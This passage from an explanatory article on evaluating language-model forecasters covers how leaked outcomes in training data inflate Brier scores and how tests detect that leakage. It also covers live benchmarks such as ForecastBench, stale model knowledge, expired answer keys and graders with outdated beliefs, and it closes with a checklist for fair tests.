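More questions would make the 0.15 and the 0.20 more precise, but would not help us choose between the rows. This is the core of Zhang and Stadie's proof that one cannot determine the amount of leakage from forecasts and outcomes alone. Without further assumptions, leakage in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.85, the difference between the observed score and the worst possible one.

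The last row also shows why equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage. If the earlier questions were harder, leakage could have raised the score on them just enough to match the later score.

### How much partial recall is worth

Even partial recall of an outcome can improve a model's score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a probability of 0.3 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.7² = 0.49. If a trace of the outcome in the training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, the score falls to 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Full recall would lower it to 0, so halfway recall gives three quarters of the gain.

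In general, let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the strength of recall, from 0 to 1. The forecast is then

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The remaining error is 1 − w times the honest error, so the Brier score improves by

(h − y)² · w(2 − w).

Even at w = 0.3, the model gets 51% of the full gain. The size of that gain depends on the first factor. If the honest forecast for an event that happened was 0.9, even perfect recall improves the score by only 0.01. The largest gains come from outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training text covered well. Two tests with the same share of leaked questions can therefore overstate a model's skill by very different amounts.

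The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast closer to the truth, but a false report in the training text could move it further away. The formula also depends on squared errors, whereas on a programming test that marks each answer right or wrong, half the recall brings only half the gain.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Since scores alone are not enough, the tester needs some outside information. One option is the date of the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so it should hardly change from one week to the next. Memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff. The test has three steps:

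1. Take questions settled within about 90 days on either side of the cutoff.
2. Compare the model's errors on the two sides, relative to those of other models or the crowd.
3. Repeat the comparison at dates that are not the model's cutoff.

If the errors jump at the cutoff and nowhere else, leakage is the likely cause. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in their backtest on Metaculus questions. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. A general change in question difficulty would have affected both models at the same time.

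The method requires an accurate cutoff, and stated cutoffs are often unreliable. A model's knowledge also rarely stops sharply, because its training data contains little text about the last months before the cutoff. Some outcomes are practically certain before they become official, so a model can legitimately predict them from text written before the cutoff. Both effects make the jump smaller. A model with no visible jump may still have memorized many outcomes from a year earlier.

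### Comparing with a clean model

The second option is to compare the tested model with a clean model, one whose cutoff comes before all the test questions. The clean model's training data contains none of the outcomes, so leakage cannot explain a change in its accuracy over time. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.06 from the earlier to the later questions, and the clean model's worsens by 0.04. The 0.02 difference is the estimated leakage, and the tester adds it to the tested model's Brier score on the earlier questions.

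The clean model and the tested model can differ in accuracy, but legitimate causes must change their accuracy at the same rate. A weak model that knows little about any period has almost no recency advantage to lose, so using it as the clean model would make a strong model's recency advantage look like leakage.

Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with a Qwen3.5 model. They chose GPT-5 as the clean model because its accuracy pattern was the most similar to Qwen's on questions that neither model could have learned. They found no significant leakage with GPT-5, but the leakage estimate rose to 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 was still an imperfect match, because its accuracy followed a different trend from Qwen's in a later check.

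### Testing the methods on a planted leak

To check whether these methods work, the researchers created leakage themselves. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, each on 95 million tokens of text that included news-style documents about 988 questions settled before April 2026. One copy's documents gave the outcomes, while the other's covered the same subjects with the outcomes removed. Both copies were therefore trained on the same recent background, but only one was trained on the answers. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

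The leaked copy had no advantage on questions without documents. One document improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The partial-recall formula predicted the gain within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. Its largest error was on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the gain.

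The jump method detected the leak. The leaked copy's advantage fell by 0.052 at the planted cutoff, while the clean copy's fell by a statistically insignificant 0.012. But the 0.052 drop was more than twice the leaked copy's average gain of 0.024 per question.

The leaked copy began to favor "no" on all questions because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and this side effect probably explains much of the difference. The bias did little harm to its score before the cutoff but more after it, when 36% of the correct answers were "yes". The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse ones after it. A jump can be a sign of contamination, but its size doesn't show how much to correct the score.

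### What the methods find in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four leading models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. The last column shows roughly how large a jump must be for the test to detect it most of the time.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump at cutoff | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
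| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | 0.053 |

None of these jumps is statistically significant. The clean-model comparison also found no significant leakage in five models that had looked better on earlier questions, with detection limits between 0.046 and 0.098. That comparison used July 2025 as its boundary, so it could not detect leakage that helped the main Qwen model equally before and after that date.

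These results rule out only large effects. Sixteen planted documents per question improved scores by about 0.04, which is below the detection limit of every one of these tests. In late 2025, the best model on ForecastBench trailed superforecasters by 0.02, so leakage too small for these tests to detect could still reverse a ranking.

The jump method did detect contamination where earlier research had documented it. On programming problems with known dates, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 9 and 9.5 percentage points, respectively, at their own cutoffs and did not fall significantly at the other dates tested.

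The researchers did find a jump for GPT-5.5 when they used a more sensitive comparison. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known. The researchers compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with the archived forecasts of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its cutoff (95% confidence interval: 0.057 to 0.124). When the researchers balanced the archived forecasts by how far in advance they were made, the fall was 0.108.

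This is moderate evidence of leakage. Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates without a cutoff. The result also depends on the stated cutoff being correct to within about a month. Zhang and Stadie do not convert the jump into a corrected score, because the planted leak showed that the two can differ by a factor of two.

### Testing on outcomes nobody knows

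Live tests avoid the problem. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a leading example. A new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Half the questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting platforms. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data on subjects such as inflation, protests and swimming records. Scores change nightly as outcomes become known, and a new model appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

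In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the questions from forecasting platforms.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human score. The company sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

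*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how much the adjustment can matter. The superforecasters' forecasts had not changed, but their published score on platform questions fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale shifted as new questions came in. Their score is also based on only 57 settled platform questions.

Another live test avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In the latest results from Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.94). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

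These results mostly describe complete systems, which can search for news and combine several models. Cassi's system writes search queries and selects recent, relevant material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning to produce the final forecast. Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind such specialized systems.

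### Old knowledge still costs points in a live test

A live test prevents models from remembering outcomes, but it does not give them equally recent knowledge. Suppose two models reason equally well and know today's date. Each estimates whether a minister it learned about will still be in office at the end of the month. One has knowledge that is five months old, and the other's is 17 months old. For an office held for four years on average, the first model should say 90% and the second 70%. Their expected Brier scores are

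0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

The second model looks much worse, although it has made no mistake in reasoning. Telling both models who held the office last week would remove most of the difference.

For its data-based questions, ForecastBench gives models a recent value of the quantity, usually about ten days old. For platform questions, it has run its own models both with and without the market price. The leaderboard now uses the Brier Index, on which higher scores are better, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Dominus calculated that the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

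The 51.5 is barely better than always answering 50%. The models may reason poorly about these questions, or they may not know what has happened since their cutoffs. The 68.1 does not show which explanation is right, because a price contains other people's conclusions as well as current information. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries that Dominus examined, 442 did significantly worse than the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, which Bastani and colleagues describe as a shortcut.

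### Giving every model the same evidence

A better way to remove differences in knowledge is to give every model the same dated news and background documents. Prophet Arena already supplies the same news sources to all the models it tests. The tester should collect the material before the outcome is known and keep an unchanged copy. The tester can later use that copy for a backtest without the leaks that come from searching today's web.

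The documents have to cover more than the event itself. A forecast about a budget vote may depend on who the finance minister is, which coalition governs and what the latest deficit figure was. If the documents cover only the vote, a model with older knowledge may fill in the rest from memory. The prompt should also give today's date.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that the developer's instructions to the model can make the comparison unfair if they contain recent news. Testers may be unable to see or remove these instructions in a commercial chatbot, so it is safer to use an interface that lets them write their own.

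Even with the same documents, models can differ in how readily they trust a page that contradicts their memory, so a poor score may still come from a stale belief. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) suggests a way to investigate this. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about past events similar to the ones the models had to forecast. When a model remembered these past events less accurately, its forecasts on open markets tended to be further from the market price.

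In a separate breakdown, a wrong memory was about three times as damaging as a missing one. This is a correlation, so the memory errors and the poor forecasts could both come from thin training data on the subject. The result still supports adding a few factual questions to a forecasting test. If a model makes a poor forecast and also names last year's minister as the current one, stale knowledge is a more likely explanation than poor reasoning.

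### Comparing models at equal knowledge age

Testers can also compare models when their knowledge is equally old. Claude Fable 5 has a January 2026 cutoff and Claude Fable 5.2 has a June 2026 cutoff, so on any given day Fable 5's knowledge is five months older. A fairer test of reasoning would compare Fable 5's forecasts from the end of June with Fable 5.2's from the end of November, when each model's knowledge is five months old.

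The two models would then answer different questions, and November's might be easier. Testers can allow for this by comparing each model with a crowd forecast from the same day. If Fable 5 scored 0.18 in June against the crowd's 0.16, and Fable 5.2 scored 0.15 in November against the crowd's 0.13, both models trailed the crowd by 0.02, and the newer model's better raw score would reflect easier questions.

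This adjustment is only approximate. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. A model would therefore look better relative to the crowd on harder questions, even with no change in skill. It helps to choose questions of similar types and with similar crowd forecasts.

Models with different cutoffs can't be compared on the same questions at the same knowledge age. Testing them on the same day shows which is more useful now, and older knowledge is a real disadvantage for anyone who uses a model without search. Testing them at equal knowledge age better shows whether a new generation reasons better. In both cases, the age should be counted from each model's effective cutoff on the subject.

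Running the same frozen model in every round of a regular benchmark such as ForecastBench can also show how fast the model's forecasts go stale. Its reasoning ability does not change, so a steady decline relative to the crowd suggests that its knowledge is becoming less useful. ForecastBench's organizers already exclude models more than a year past their cutoffs when they estimate question difficulty.

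### Scores with and without search

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls effective search arguably the most important part of good forecasting. A test that always allows search therefore measures both how well a system finds news and how well it reasons, while banning search entirely favors the model with the newest training data.

Testing each model in three conditions separates these effects. The Brier scores in this example are invented:

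| What the model receives | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The question and today's date | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| The same, plus shared evidence | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| The same as the first, plus its own search | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Model A does worse than Model B without evidence but better when both have the same documents, so its main weakness is outdated knowledge. It is also worse at searching, since its own search helps it less than the shared documents do. A single score from the first or last row would have made Model B look like the better forecaster.

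ForecastBench has two leaderboards, a Baseline board for models without tools and a Tournament board that allows search and any other improvement. The boards contain different systems, so comparing them does not measure the effect of search. The organizers told Dominus that they plan to retire the Baseline board.

Search should be tested live, because date filters let too much later information through on past questions.

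### Answer keys that have expired

The test itself can also contain stale knowledge, because its answer key records what was true when someone wrote it. In 2023, the benchmark SelfAware gave China as the world's most populous country. A model now gets credit for repeating that old fact but not for correctly answering India.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in five widely used benchmarks. The researchers selected questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared these with the benchmarks' answer keys. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but the key marked it wrong.

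| Benchmark | Year released | Key differs from current answer | GPT-4o mini wrongly marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

These percentages cover only the questions about changeable facts, and they are probably too high. In a manual check, about 10% of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence, and each such mistake can make a correct key look outdated. BoolQ's rate of 64% suggests errors in the comparison, because its questions are yes-or-no and even random answers should disagree with the key only about half the time.

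GPT-4o mini also extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results, which may have favored its own responses. Judging by the figures for Natural Questions, it gave the current answer to nearly every question with an expired key. The other seven models were wrongly marked down on 8% to 22% of the questions, so the problem is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

When a test's answer key has expired, models that still give the old answers score higher than models that have learned the new facts, which is the reverse of what happens with a current key. A developer could then mistake an improvement in current knowledge for a loss of accuracy.

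Supplying evidence can make this worse if the evidence is as old as the answer key. BoolQ comes with a short passage for each question. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the key, but with the passages they matched the key 12.2 points more often.

The simplest remedy is to put a date in every question. "Which country had the most people in January 2020?" has an answer that does not change. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this in a benchmark of 1,913 claims in Japanese, where every label applies to a stated time. However, the benchmark cannot test whether a model knows what is true on any other date. A test of current knowledge still needs someone to update its answers regularly.

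A key can also be incomplete, for example by listing only one of several correct names. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders who relied on the key wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key was incomplete. Testers can therefore usually trust a match with the key, but should check the facts before rejecting an answer that doesn't match.

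### Graders with stale beliefs

Researchers often use a language model to grade another model's answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The grader has its own knowledge cutoff. If a new finance minister took office after that date, the grader may reject the new minister's name.

A current answer key should prevent this, but graders do not always follow the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with either a random name or value of the same type or a plausible wrong answer. They then asked 13 models to grade strictly by the altered key. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on FreshQA, a question set that includes changing facts. Random verdicts would score 50%.

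| Grader | Original key → random replacement | Original key → plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% → 64% | 98% → 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% → 70% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98% → 70% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 98% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 95% | 100% → 100% |

The graders often rejected answers that matched the altered answer key. They did much better when the altered key agreed with their own beliefs, which shows that they were able to follow the instructions. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

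A new minister's name is more like a plausible replacement than a random one, so the second column is probably the better guide to real updates. The errors in that column are small except for GPT-4o's. But the altered answers were false, and nobody seems to have measured how often a grader rejects answers that became true after its cutoff. GPT-5 and Qwen with reasoning did better, which suggests that a stronger grader helps.

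Without an answer key, a grader can judge answers only from its own knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts on news claims from 2025 contained almost no information, which would make it a poor judge of answers about that year. Pęzik and colleagues avoided this problem in their news test by using only their grader's ratings of how well each answer matched the dated key, and not its ratings of factual accuracy. They compared the grader's ratings with those of two people on 500 questions.

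Reference material can mislead a grader too. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models whether answers cited internet standards that newer documents had replaced. The graders saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some conditions, they also received a record that was supposed to list replacements but had gaps. These are the results for 24 outdated citations missing from the record:

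| Grader | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record made every grader worse, even though each grader also had the evidence it needed to notice the replacement. Warning the graders that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for the three larger commercial models, but those models also wrongly flagged more older standards that were still valid. An outdated or incomplete list of office-holders could mislead a grader in a similar way.

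A grader's mistakes matter even more when developers train a model on its verdicts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026), a grader rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Yue did not test outdated beliefs, but a grader that rejects recent facts might similarly teach a model to avoid them.

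### A checklist for a fair test

1. Ask about outcomes that nobody knows yet, and keep every forecast with its date.
2. If only past questions are available, use ones settled after the model's release. Otherwise, look for a jump at the cutoff or use a clean model for comparison, and report the smallest leak the test could detect.
3. Measure the model's effective cutoff on the subject and report its knowledge age with the score.
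4. Tell every model today's date. Test it with the question alone, with shared evidence from before the outcome, and with its own search.
5. To compare reasoning, match models by knowledge age and score them against a crowd forecast from the same day.
6. If the prompt contains a market price, report what copying that price would have scored.
7. Put a date on every question and answer, and check changeable answers again before each use.
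8. Try the grader on facts newer than its cutoff, and have a person check a sample of the answers it rejects.
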